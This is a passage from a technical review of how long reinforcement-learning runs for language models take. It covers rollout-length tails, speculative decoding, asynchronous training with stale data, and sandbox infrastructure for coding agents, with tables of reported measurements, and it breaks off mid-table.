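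Li and colleagues model generation time as a fixed part plus a part that grows with the number of rollouts. A straight line through the two PPO measurements gives a fixed part of about 29 seconds and about 0.04 seconds per rollout. More chips would shrink the part that grows with rollouts but leave most of the fixed part. Two measurements are weak evidence that the relationship is linear. Tencent's system also lets unfinished rollouts carry on into the next update, so 29 seconds is not how long a complete rollout takes.

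### The minimum length of a synchronous run

Suppose that grading, training and sending out the weights take no time at all. If the longest rollout in each batch has L tokens and the model generates v tokens per second, a run of K updates takes at least

K × L / v.

A rollout of 64,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second takes 640 seconds, or about 11 minutes. A run of 1,000 such updates takes at least 7.4 days. If each update waits for a task that takes eight hours, the same 1,000 updates take 333 days. The table adds the 15 and 120 updates that two of Tencent's GRPO runs needed, as well as their limit of about 16,000 tokens per rollout:

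| Longest rollout | Time per update | 15 updates | 120 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 2.7 minutes | 40 minutes | 5.3 hours | 1.9 days |
| 64,000 tokens | 10.7 minutes | 2.7 hours | 21 hours | 7.4 days |
| Eight hours | 8 hours | 5 days | 40 days | 333 days |

This minimum hardly matters for rollouts of a few thousand tokens. Even at 64,000 tokens, an RL run would need about 2,300 sequential updates to last as long as the 17 days estimated for pretraining LLaMA-3 70B. With eight-hour tasks, it would need only 51. Whether a run on long tasks takes days or most of a year therefore depends largely on how much larger batches can reduce the number of updates.

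### The long tail

A synchronous update waits for its longest rollout even when nearly all the others are short. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and questions graded by another model, with rollouts limited to 16,000 tokens. Three quarters of the rollouts ended within about 1,100 tokens, but the longest were 25 to 32 times the median length. Generation took about 70 per cent of the training time.

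*Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes larger runs at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. In one, the last few very long groups of rollouts took up nearly half of the generation time. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 46 per cent of the chips' capacity was idle in runs at ByteDance. In one update, the first chip to finish its rollouts was then idle for about 76 per cent of the generation stage. In Zhao and colleagues' small test, which produced the most extreme figures, the system spent 46 to 82 per cent of the generation time waiting for a single remaining rollout.

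Larger batches make a long wait more likely. In that test, 2.18 per cent of rollouts exceeded 16,000 tokens. If lengths were independent, the chance of at least one such rollout would be 16 per cent in a batch of eight and 94 per cent in a batch of 128. A larger batch therefore reduces K but raises t towards the time taken by the longest rollout allowed. Once nearly every batch contains a rollout at the limit, further increases add no more waiting, provided there are enough chips to run all the rollouts at once.

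Generation takes up most of an update in all four studies:

| Study | Longest rollout allowed | Generation's share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 16,000 tokens | 66–72% |
| Zhao and colleagues | up to 16,000 tokens | 64–82% |
| He and colleagues | 16,000 tokens | 84–91% |
| He and colleagues | 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |
| Qin and colleagues | 41,000–98,000 tokens | 63–87% |

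These shares depend on the cluster, and more chips would change them. They also change during a run. In one of ByteDance's runs, the average rollout grew from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 over 320 updates as the model learned to reason at greater length, so late updates took much longer than early ones.

Filtering can add to the wait. *ARC* (2026) reports that the share of usable groups fell from 53 to 27 per cent over 88 updates of a production run. To keep the same number of usable groups, the system had to generate about twice as many groups by the end as at the start. Generating the extra groups alongside the rest mainly requires more chips, but starting them only after others have failed the filter also lengthens the wait.

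Part of the tail comes from poor scheduling. In Qin and colleagues' system, the chips ran out of memory for the caches early in the generation stage, so the system paused some rollouts and later recomputed their caches. Long rollouts that started late or were paused finished even later. Rollouts of the same prompt also tend to have similar lengths, so a system that keeps each prompt's rollouts together can leave one machine with all the long ones.

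Seer, the scheduler that Qin and colleagues built, runs one attempt at each prompt early to estimate how long the others will take. It then starts the prompts with the longest expected rollouts first, divides rollouts into chunks and moves them to machines with free memory. Together with faster decoding, this cut the time spent in the tail by 72 to 94 per cent and raised the output per second by 44 to 104 per cent. Such large reductions mean that much of the tail in ordinary systems is a queueing problem, which better software or more machines can solve. Seer needs a shared store for the caches, which can reach tens of terabytes in a single update. It also still has to wait for the longest rollout, and in its largest workload even the average rollout had 39,000 tokens.

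### Shortening the wait with fresh data

Asynchronous RL avoids much of the wait by training on rollouts from slightly older versions of the policy. Other methods keep the data up to date, but each has drawbacks.

#### Regrouping long prompts

Gao and colleagues' system, RollPacker, collects the long rollouts into a few updates so that the other updates can finish quickly. For a batch of 128 prompts with eight attempts each, it starts 160 prompts with ten attempts each and keeps whatever finishes first. Prompts that take too long go into a queue. When the queue holds 128 prompts, the system runs them in one long round and lets every attempt finish.

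In a test with four short rounds and one long one, regrouping alone made training 1.48 times as fast. The complete system, which also speeds up grading and overlaps some of the work, was 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as veRL, a widely used RL framework. Accuracy followed almost the same curve.

Regrouping can lower the minimum length of a run. In an invented example where one update in five takes 64,000 tokens and the other four take 8,000 each, 1,000 updates need at least 2.2 days instead of 7.4. But this works only when most tasks are short. If every task takes eight hours, regrouping can't make any update shorter.

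The system saves time but uses more computation, because it starts 1,600 attempts to keep 1,024 and later reruns the postponed prompts from the beginning. The extra attempts also fill the memory, so more attempts have to pause. Every prompt is eventually used, but a short round keeps only the first eight of ten attempts to finish, which favours short answers. The accuracy curves suggest that this bias did little harm in these runs, though it could matter more if the policy were learning to think for longer.

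#### Cutting rollouts short

The simplest remedy is to truncate long rollouts. Lowering the limit from 64,000 tokens to 16,000 cuts the minimum time per update to a quarter. However, an attempt that is cut off before it reaches an answer usually earns no reward, so training discourages long reasoning even where it would have succeeded. *DORA* (2026) calls long rollouts indispensable because they carry so much of the learning signal. In the ByteDance run whose average rollout grew to 10,000 tokens, a limit of 4,000 would have been harmless at the start but would have cut off most of what the model later learned to write.

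Another form of truncation saves the unfinished text and continues it after the next update. This loses less work, but the first part of the rollout then comes from an older version of the policy than the rest.

#### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding reduces the number of sequential passes the policy must make. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in a single pass, as if they were finished text. The policy keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. The acceptance rule guarantees the same distribution of outputs as ordinary generation, so the rollouts count as fresh.

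If the policy accepts each proposed token with probability a, and the draft contains g tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

With a = 0.8, this gives 2.95 tokens per pass for three proposed tokens and 4.2 for seven, and it can't exceed 5 however long the draft is. Speculative decoding therefore reduces the number of sequential passes by a modest factor, but a rollout twice as long still needs twice as many passes.

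Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, tested the method at NVIDIA on eight-billion-parameter models and 32 chips. These are measured times per update:

| Starting model | Generation without drafts | Generation with drafts | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100.0 s | 56.6 s | 151.2 s → 107.5 s (1.41 times as fast) |
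| Model already trained to reason | 133.6 s | 87.0 s | 185.3 s → 137.4 s (1.35 times as fast) |

For the base model, the policy produced 3.32 tokens per pass, but generation became only 1.8 times as fast because drafting and checking take time too. Longer drafts added to this overhead. With the reasoning model, drafting five tokens instead of three made generation slower than not drafting. A method that needs less compute, copying likely continuations from earlier text, took about twice as long as ordinary generation on that model.

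For a model of 235 billion parameters, Iso and colleagues report only simulator projections. In the best synchronous case on 512 chips, generation is 6.49 times as fast, but the whole update is only 2.22 times as fast because training and the other stages take as long as before. With asynchronous RL on 2,048 chips, the projected speedup is about 2.5-fold. Iso and colleagues advise using these figures more for trends than for absolute values.

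Speculative decoding should help most near the end of generation, when a chip has only a few rollouts left. Its arithmetic units are then nearly idle and can check several tokens in almost the same time as one. With hundreds of rollouts the units are busy, so checking drafted tokens that the policy then rejects slows generation. Seer therefore changes how many tokens it drafts as rollouts finish.

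The method also needs drafts that stay good as the policy changes with every update. *NgramRL* (2026) points out that a separate draft model needs memory that RL has already filled. Qin and colleagues instead take drafts from other attempts at the same prompt. In a simulation, the policy produced 2.53 tokens per pass when it could copy from 15 finished attempts, compared with 1.70 when it could copy only from earlier text in the same attempt.

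A method by He and colleagues uses attempts from previous passes over the data as drafts. They found that 75 to 95 per cent of tokens could be reused, in runs that went through the same prompts 50 to 100 times. Tencent's six-update run made only about five passes over its problems, and the policy changed more between passes, so old attempts would probably have made poorer drafts. The large batches that reduce K may therefore make this kind of drafting less effective.

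#### More chips per rollout, and faster chips

Adding compute can shorten the tail somewhat, so *DORA* goes a little too far in saying that it cannot flatten the tail. Zhao and colleagues split the model across eight chips instead of two, so that each chip had fewer weights to read. The time per token for a single rollout fell from 15.4 milliseconds to 9.6, a speedup of 1.6 times from four times as many chips. With 128 rollouts, the same change slowed generation by 26 per cent because the chips spent more time exchanging data. They therefore switch to the wider split only once few rollouts remain, which shortened the whole update by up to 27 per cent.

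*BatchGen* (2026) reports a smaller gain from a similar method. The last eight or fewer of 256 rollouts took 30 to 80 per cent of the generation time, and spreading them over the idle chips cut that time by 5 to 10 per cent. Qin and colleagues found that using idle machines this way often helped little and sometimes made things worse, because communication is slower between machines than within one.

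Hardware built for speed could generate tokens much faster. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) estimates that future designs can easily reach 2,000 tokens per second for a single user, but that 10,000 would need smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms. At 2,000 tokens per second, a 64,000-token rollout takes 32 seconds, and the minimum time for 1,000 updates drops from 7.4 days to about nine hours. For an eight-hour task, faster generation shortens only the time the policy spends generating tokens. If the policy spends half of the eight hours waiting for programs to run, each update still takes at least four hours, however fast generation becomes.

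Speed also costs money, because the fastest settings run fewer rollouts at once, so each reading of the weights serves fewer of them. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of notes on a lecture about these costs, describes "fast modes" that AI companies sell at about six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. The last gains in speed are the most expensive. *Serving Intelligence*, a set of slides on hardware limits, estimates that running 5 to 10 per cent below top speed makes a system more than five times as efficient. An RL run could limit the expense by using the fast setting only for rollouts that delay the update.

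### Whether RL needs sequential computation in principle

All these remedies still require some steps to run in sequence. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* argues that this is unavoidable for many problems. It calls a problem parallel if a circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows very slowly with the length of the input (as a power of its logarithm). Otherwise, it calls the problem inherently serial.

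One example is a row of cells that change step by step according to their neighbours. For some rules, there is no known general way to find the state after many steps without computing the steps in between. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

Much of the paper's evidence concerns answering questions rather than training. On mathematics tests, one long chain of reasoning beats a majority vote among several shorter ones that use the same number of tokens in total. The paper also constructs decision problems in which even an approximately optimal policy needs many sequential steps to choose its action. These results help explain why reasoning models write long rollouts and why a low token limit can prevent them from solving some problems. They affect training indirectly, since a policy that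 needs 64,000 tokens to solve a problem also needs to generate that many each time it solves the problem in training.

The paper separately argues that parallel computation cannot substitute for serial computation in RL training. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO need an unbiased estimate of the reward that the current policy earns. The reward at step 500 depends on the state at step 500, which the policy can in general reach only by taking the 499 steps before it. Running many attempts in parallel makes the estimate less noisy but does not make any attempt shorter.

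That conclusion is broader than the argument supports. The argument gives a minimum time for one estimate, and hence for one update, but doesn't establish how many updates must happen in sequence. The 333 days in the earlier example come from 1,000 sequential updates of eight hours each, and the argument accounts only for the eight hours.

Even the eight hours are not an absolute minimum. The theory covers the worst case, and many practical tasks may have shortcuts or good approximate solutions. Without unbiased estimates, training is no longer guaranteed to reach the best possible policy, but a company needs only a better one. A critic can estimate the outcome of a rollout from its first part, so an update need not wait for the end. This introduces bias, which held back some versions of PPO in Wei and colleagues' tests.

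The paper lists imitation learning, which trains on recorded examples of good behaviour, as the parallel counterpart of RL. Imitation learning and pretraining run in parallel because people or other models produced their data step by step before training began, and each recording can be reused for any number of updates. RL has to generate new data after each update because the policy has changed. A company that already has good solutions to an eight-hour task can train on all of them at once. It needs to wait eight hours per update only for what the policy must learn from its own complete attempts.

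## Generating and training at the same time, and the cost of old data

In asynchronous RL, the trainer uses whichever rollouts have finished, so the time between updates, t, no longer depends on the longest rollout in a batch. The drawback is that the policy learns from text its older versions wrote. The staleness of this data is the number of updates between the version that produced a rollout and the version that learns from it.

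### How the wait disappears

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, describe a system from Tsinghua University and Ant Research that gives three quarters of the chips to generation and one quarter to training. It works as follows:

1. Each generating machine works on many rollouts at once and starts a new one whenever one finishes.
2. A finished rollout goes to the grader and then, with its reward, into a queue.
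3. Once the queue holds a full batch, the trainer takes it, oldest rollouts first, and updates the policy.
4. The generating machines pause briefly, load the new weights, recompute the caches of their unfinished rollouts, and continue each one from where it stopped.
5. A controller stops launching new rollouts when generation gets too far ahead of training.

Because of step 4, a single rollout can contain text from several versions of the policy. Refreshing the weights mid-rollout, instead of waiting for the longest rollout to end, raised the generating machines' output by 12 to 17 per cent.

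Step 5 caps staleness. With batch size B and cap S, the controller lets the machines start at most (i + S + 1) × B rollouts in total by the time the policy has had i updates. If S is zero, they can start only one batch per policy version, which is synchronous RL.

Suppose every task takes eight hours and the trainer makes an update every ten minutes. A rollout that begins under version 100 ends when the trainer has reached version 148, so its first tokens are 48 updates old by then. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) gives the general rule that the maximum lag is the generation time divided by the time per update, rounded up. If the machine generating the rollout keeps version 100 to the end, all the tokens are 48 updates old. If it refreshes its weights during the rollout, the age falls from 48 updates for the first tokens to almost zero for the last. Any time the rollout then spends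 in the queue adds to its age.

When each rollout takes eight hours, the generating machines must have 48 batches in progress to deliver one every ten minutes. With 1,024 rollouts per batch, that means running about 49,000 rollouts at the same time.

Adding chips also makes the data older, because the trainer can update the policy more often during the eight hours a task still takes. In Piché and colleagues' system, doubling the number of chips doubles the lag of the earliest tokens. Extra chips end up idle in a synchronous run, whereas in an asynchronous run they stay busy but the policy may learn less from each rollout.

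### Why old rollouts mislead an update

The gradient is supposed to show how to improve the current policy's rollouts. Suppose an older version used a method in 20 per cent of its attempts and the current one uses it in 2 per cent. A batch from the older version contains ten times as many of these attempts as a batch from the current one would, so much of the update concerns behaviour that the policy has already mostly dropped.

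The usual correction is to weight each piece of text by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. In this example the ratio is 0.1, and multiplying each such attempt's contribution by 0.1 restores the right mix on average. But the ratio for a whole rollout is the product of its tokens' ratios, which quickly becomes extreme. If each of 10,000 tokens has become 0.1 per cent more likely, the product is about 22,000, and that rollout outweighs the rest of the batch.

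Most systems therefore use a separate ratio for each token and restrict it. Clipping limits how much a token can count once its ratio leaves a set band, and masking removes the token from the update. Either method reduces the noise but biases the gradient, because it gives less weight to the tokens on which the two policies disagree most. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin et al., 2026) analyses this trade-off for ratios of whole rollouts. In its convergence bound, once the size of the gradient estimates is limited, delay does harm only through the bias that the limit introduces.

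PPO has a further problem with old data. Its clipping keeps the policy close to the version that wrote the rollouts, so very old rollouts pull the policy back towards a worse version. Fu and colleagues solve this with Hilton and colleagues' separated form of PPO, except that they limit the change relative to the weights just before each update instead of a running average. They tested both forms of PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with scores from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for school students:

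| Staleness cap (training steps) | Tokens used in training per second | Score with standard PPO | Score with separated PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 129,000 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 269,000 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 357,000 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 357,000 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 372,000 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 382,000 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| None | 397,000 | 34.0% | 36.9% |

A cap of two steps already makes the system 2.8 times as fast as the synchronous version. Removing the cap brings this only to 3.1 times and costs about five points even with separated PPO. For rollouts of this length, at most 32,000 tokens, there is little reason to accept very old data. (Each step here contains several updates, so staleness in updates is higher than the table suggests.)

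#### Hard problems produce the oldest data

Hard problems usually take longer rollouts, so the model is updated more times before each rollout ends. GRPO makes this worse because it can't compute advantages until the slowest attempt in a group has finished.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the staleness that builds up while a rollout is being written from the staleness that builds up in the queue. If the generating machines produce more than the trainer can use, the queue grows and the rollouts in it age by one update with every training step, without making training any faster. A system can throw away the surplus, but a rule that discards the oldest rollouts would mostly discard rollouts on hard problems. Timeouts similarly favour short answers, which is why He, Jin and colleagues exclude systems with timeouts from their analysis.

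When deciding which text to discard, Li, Ling and colleagues count the time it spent queueing in full, but discount the time spent generating it if the newer policy assigns the text about the same probability as the old one did. This method gave an average score of 41.3 per cent on six mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent when they discarded text by age alone.

### From game-playing agents to language models

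Asynchronous RL was common in game-playing agents before anyone used it on language models. In A3C (2016), many copies of an agent played at once, and each applied its updates to shared weights without waiting for the others. IMPALA (2018) ran playing and learning on separate machines and used capped importance ratios to correct for the lag between them. Today's systems for language models follow IMPALA's design.

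*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) reports experiments in which stale or reused data slowed training. A Dota game lasts about 45 minutes, but the machines ran it at half speed, so it took about 90 minutes. The trainer made an update roughly every two seconds. If the machines had sent their data only at the end of a game, the data from the opening moves would have been about 2,700 updates old.

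Instead, they sent data from unfinished games about once a minute. This cut the data's age to around 34 updates, close to the 32 updates between one published set of weights and the next. The trainer could use part of a game because the agent earned rewards along the way, for instance for collecting resources, and a critic estimated how the rest of the game would go.

### Four systems for language models

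Fu and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, using the same number of training steps in the synchronous and asynchronous runs. Asynchronous training took 14.8 hours for the smallest model and 31.1 hours for the largest, compared with 33.6 and 46.4 hours using the synchronous framework veRL. Final scores hardly changed, so training on data up to four steps old for code and eight for mathematics did not noticeably increase the number of updates needed. The asynchronous runs were faster because each step took less time.

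PipelineRL sends out new weights after every update. Piché and colleagues used it to train a seven-billion-parameter model for 1,000 updates of 1,024 rollouts each, and compared this run with others that alternated between generating and training. The best stable alternating run made 32 updates from each round of rollouts, and training diverged at 64. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast, though this is approximate because the speed of the alternating runs was estimated from tests on fewer chips. PipelineRL's oldest tokens were older than any in the alternating runs, but the spread of its importance ratios resembled that of a run with only eight updates per round.

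Two other systems finish every rollout with the model version that started it. In ByteDance's *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025), each generating machine fetches new weights when it has finished its own rollouts. If several machines have only a few long rollouts left, the software moves these onto one machine and frees the others. This adds little time because a chip generates a few dozen rollouts almost as fast as a handful.

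*DORA*, from the delivery company Meituan, runs several versions of the policy at once. As an old version's rollouts finish, the software reassigns that version's machines to the newest version and moves the remaining rollouts and their caches to other machines. When Meituan's engineers switched off this reallocation, generation took 2.3 times as long as in synchronous RL. Overlapping generation and training can therefore make a run slower if the machines are poorly allocated.

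| System | Chips | Gain in speed | Result of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL, by Fu and colleagues | 128–384 H800s | Training time 1.5–2.3 times shorter than with veRL | Scores from 0.9 points below to 1.4 above synchronous runs |
| PipelineRL, by Piché and colleagues | 128 H100s | Same reward about twice as fast | Scores comparable with similar published models |
| Laminar, by Sheng and colleagues | Up to 1,024 H800s | Up to 5.48 times as many tokens per second | Same reward 1.59–1.77 times as fast as with veRL |
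| *DORA*, test cluster | 128 H800s | 2.12 times as many tokens per second | Reward close to the synchronous run over 100 steps |
| *DORA*, production | 4,096 accelerators | Generation 3.6–6.2 times as fast | Telecom support tasks up from 47.6% to 99.3% |

The speeds in the table measure different things. Tokens per second doesn't measure how much the policy learns from each token, so the time to a given reward is the better measure. By that measure, Laminar's gain is much smaller than its 5.48-fold gain in throughput, though some of the gap may arise because 5.48 is the best result across several cluster sizes. The impressive production score for *DORA* is compared only with the model's score before training. Without a synchronous run of the same model, we can't tell what score fresh data would have given.

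### What old data costs

How much old data harms training depends heavily on how the algorithm treats it. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* tests the most extreme case, with 1,024 updates on each round of rollouts. With GRPO's usual clipping, the average scores of five models were 4 to 9 points lower than with four updates per round. As the policy changed, more and more tokens fell outside the clipping band of 0.8 to 1.2 and stopped contributing to the updates. Widening the band to between 0 and 5 restored the early progress, but the run later collapsed.

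The collapse came from failed attempts. Every update makes the tokens of a failed attempt less likely, and hundreds of updates on the same attempts can make one of these tokens almost impossible. The policy would then almost never write the text that follows it. But the ratio of each later token takes the preceding text as given, so it can still be normal. Training therefore keeps making these later tokens less likely, which damages the policy. The remedy, called μ-GRPO, drops a failed attempt entirely once the ratio of any of its tokens falls below a very small threshold.

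Four of the five models trained on old data with μ-GRPO scored slightly higher than with standard GRPO, and training was 1.53 times as fast on average. The exception, an eight-billion-parameter model, finished in 25.9 hours instead of 58.2 but scored 2.1 points lower. Most of these runs alternated between generating and training. In the one fully asynchronous test, μ-GRPO cut the time from 22.3 hours to 17.4 with almost the same score. The trainer spent 0.6 per cent of its time waiting for data, down from 24.2 per cent.

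Longer tasks with tools seem less forgiving. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on rollouts of up to 128,000 tokens. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Masking every token whose ratio left a set band kept training stable. Hou and colleagues also replaced GRPO's groups with a single attempt per prompt and a critic, so that no finished rollout has to wait for others. This version trained stably for about 1,000 steps:

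| Test | Standard GRPO, before collapse | GRPO with masking | Single attempts with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME (mathematics) | 54.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | – | 27.0% | 29.8% |

Most of the improvement in mathematics came from masking. The further gain from single attempts may have little to do with staleness, because the switch also raised the number of different prompts in each batch from 16 to 128. Z.AI used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, so it works at a large scale.

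Li, Ling and colleagues compared asynchronous and synchronous training directly. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests:

| Training | Eight-billion-parameter model, no tools | Four-billion-parameter model, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, all rollouts used | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, surplus rollouts discarded | 41.3% | 47.9% |

In a separate timing test on six chips, the average time per update fell from 97 seconds in the synchronous run to 26 in the asynchronous one, or 28 with discarding. The loss of 16 points with tools is large, but the asynchronous runs used ordinary clipping, without the separation that helped so much in Fu and colleagues' tests. With discarding, the run without tools matched the synchronous score in 47 per cent less chip time. In another experiment, learning was slower at first when the system accepted older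 rollouts, most clearly when they could be eight updates old. Such staleness raises K, the number of updates needed, which cancels part of the gain in t.

He, Jin and colleagues limit the average importance ratio of a group instead of each individual ratio. Suppose the limit is 1.2 and four attempts have ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 4, which average 1.5. A method that removes every attempt above the limit would discard the fourth. Their method multiplies all four ratios by 0.8, which lowers the average to 1.2 and preserves each attempt's relative weight. When every rollout was 128 updates old, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 per cent on a standard mathematics test with this method, 55.4 per cent with removal, and 35.3 per cent with ordinary GRPO. With fresh data, the three methods ended at similar scores.

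In their theory, the guaranteed rate of convergence stays the same as long as delays grow no faster than the 3/8 power of the number of updates, so a run with 16 times as many updates could tolerate delays about 2.8 times as long. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in experiments their method did much better than ordinary GRPO even at delays of well over 100 updates. But He, Jin and colleagues simulated the delays, so they did not measure how much time an actual system would save.

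The longest rollout in any of these experiments is 128,000 tokens, which takes about 21 minutes at 100 tokens per second, plus the time for tools. There is no comparable evidence for tasks that last eight hours.

### Whether to accept old data

Some teams have kept to synchronous training because of these drawbacks. Gao and colleagues' RollPacker and Qin and colleagues' Seer both reduce the delay caused by the longest rollouts while using only fresh ones. RollPacker trains slightly more than twice as fast as veRL, a speedup about as large as AReaL's. The models and clusters differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a well-designed synchronous system may lose little by avoiding old data when tasks vary in length.

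The teams that compared several systems disagree about which is fastest. Fu and colleagues found AReaL clearly faster than veRL at the same final score. In Sheng and colleagues' test, veRL raised the reward faster than AReaL and every other asynchronous system except the team's own, because the others lost more to staleness than they gained in speed. The starting models may explain some of the disagreement. Fu and colleagues started from models that had already learned to reason at length, so each update probably changed the policy less. A rollout eight steps old does less harm if the policy has barely changed since. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Piché and colleagues started from a base model whose behaviour changed rapidly and still found a twofold gain. Each team also knew its own system best and may have tuned it better than its rivals'.

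Researchers also disagree about whether to refresh the weights in mid-rollout. Fu and colleagues prove that a rollout generated by several versions of the model is equivalent to one generated by a single combined policy, so the recorded probabilities are enough to correct it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that PipelineRL's refreshes led to faster progress and higher final performance than alternating phases of generation and training, and that staleness limits of four and eight worked equally well. Sheng and colleagues and *DORA* argue that mixing versions slows learning, and both found that systems with mixed rollouts did worse than their own. *The Art of Scaling* doesn't settle the dispute, because it compared refreshes with alternating phases, not with a system that runs several versions side by side.

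The difference between synchronous and asynchronous training is also less stark than it sounds, because most synchronous runs make several updates from each batch, and every update after the first uses slightly old data. For short tasks, a small amount of staleness gives most of the speedup and does very little harm. If all tasks are long, regrouping doesn't help a synchronous system, and the case for accepting old data is much stronger.

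### The delay that remains

Asynchronous RL allows frequent updates during long tasks, but only as many as the staleness cap permits. With a cap of S, each batch must come from rollouts that began at most S updates earlier. If every rollout takes H hours, at most S + 1 updates can happen in that time, and a run of K updates takes at least

K × H / (S + 1).

For 1,000 updates on eight-hour tasks, with enough machines and no time lost on anything else, this gives:

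| Staleness cap (updates) | Minimum length of the run | Rounds of eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 333 days | 1,000 |
| 1 | 167 days | 500 |
| 8 | 37 days | 111 |
| 48 | 6.8 days | about 20 |
| 999 | 8 hours | 1 |

The last row shows why the number of updates can be misleading. All 1,000 updates would use rollouts that the starting model began, so the run would end before anyone had seen how the improved policy does on a complete task. The steps that have to happen in sequence are the rounds, where the policy tries what it learned from the previous round.

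A larger batch can reduce the number of rounds just as well. The run with a cap of 48 takes about as long as 20 synchronous updates with batches 49 times as large, and uses the same number of rollouts. If the larger batches are below the critical batch size, the model should learn about as much from them without using stale data. If they are above it, many smaller updates on old data may make better use of the rollouts.

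The number of rounds a policy needs probably depends on what it can already do. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* reports that, with the total number of updates fixed, training with a single round of generation scored only 2.3 points below the best result, which took four rounds. A few rounds were enough for mathematics problems that the model could partly solve from the start. A policy that almost never succeeds has little to learn from in its first round and would probably need more rounds.

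If each rollout takes eight hours, the trainer has no outcome to learn from until eight hours have passed, even with unlimited chips. The improved policy finishes its first complete attempt after sixteen hours. Updating the weights mid-rollout lets the policy apply what it has learned to the rest of a task already under way, but the outcome still arrives only at the end. Learning sooner requires some measure of progress during the task, such as the small rewards and the critic in the Dota project.

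## Why environments resist parallel data collection

Parallel rollouts need environments as well as chips. A company may be unable to run enough copies of the same environment at once, or it may have too few different environments to teach the policy much. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 122 coding runs at Amazon that used many copies of few environments. An average run started about 26,000 sandboxes, which are isolated containers or virtual machines where the policy can run commands without disturbing other programs. But it used only 24 to 88 task images, the stored disks from which sandboxes start, each with the code and software for a task.

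### Running thousands of copies

For each attempt to fix a bug, Amazon's system starts a sandbox that contains the faulty code. The policy reads files, runs commands and edits the code. When it stops, the trainer copies the policy's changes into a second, clean sandbox, where tests determine the reward, and then deletes both sandboxes. Without a clean start, files left over from one attempt could help or spoil the next.

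A sandbox needs memory for as long as it exists but uses processors only occasionally. In Amazon's sampled runs, sandboxes spent 74 to 91 per cent of their time waiting for the model to generate the next action. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90 per cent of DeepSeek's sandboxes used at most 5 per cent of the processor capacity they had requested. DeepSeek can therefore put 3,200 containers on one machine, and about 160 machines have run about 380,000 sandboxes at once. At Amazon, sandboxes cost an estimated 1.7 to 4.0 per cent as much as the graphics processors. For software tasks, then, running extra copies of the environment costs little compared with generating the policy's text.

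Starting many copies at once is harder. Amazon's system received 132 requests for new sandboxes in one second, against an average of 1.8 per second, and a single DeepSeek job can request 32,000. Each sandbox needs an image of several gigabytes, and the images and task files that DeepSeek used in one week came to more than 130 terabytes, too much for any one machine to store. In a test with 8,192 containers, the tasks took over an hour when the system downloaded whole images first, and about 35 minutes when it fetched only the parts that programs read. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes another remedy, saving a snapshot of each prepared environment so that a new sandbox resumes in seconds. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that start-up matters most for short rollouts, because it takes up a larger share of their total time.

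Shared services can also fail under the load. Amazon first rented sandboxes from a hosted service that by default accepted 30 calls of each type per second. When many short rollouts ended together, requests to stop sandboxes reached about 117 per second and some rollouts timed out. Amazon later ran sandboxes on its own machines. In one batch of 1,000, up to 65 were placed on a single machine, and 254 of the 1,000 failed to get a network address at the first attempt. When the system put at most three on each machine, none failed. With such fixes, half the sandboxes in a burst of 10,000 requests were ready in 116 seconds, and all were ready in 308.

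Some crashes come from an agent's own commands. At DeepSeek, one agent searched every file on the system and triggered a bug that crashed the operating system's kernel. Containers on the same machine often share a kernel, so a kernel crash can end other rollouts too. Another agent ran a command that prints the same letter forever, and the log grew to tens of gigabytes.

Yan and colleagues measured how much this slows training by tracing what the trainer was waiting for in 3,734 training steps. Getting a sandbox for the rollout took at most 0.9 per cent of the time. Getting a fresh one for grading took 4.5 to 6.8 per cent, and running the tests took 8 to 11 per cent with one set of tests but 38 per cent with two. Keeping grading sandboxes ready in advance cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but three pairs of runs showed no clear gain in training speed. Slow graders can therefore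 matter more than slow sandboxes, at least when training is asynchronous.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, tested two remedies for slow and failing environments in ROLL Flash, a training system from Alibaba. Most rollouts finished within seconds, but slow start-up and network delays stretched some to minutes. While one rollout waits for its environment, ROLL Flash uses the chips to generate actions for others. It can also start more rollouts than it needs and keep the first to finish. The table gives total training times for software tasks and for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form:

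| Setup | Software tasks | ALFWorld |
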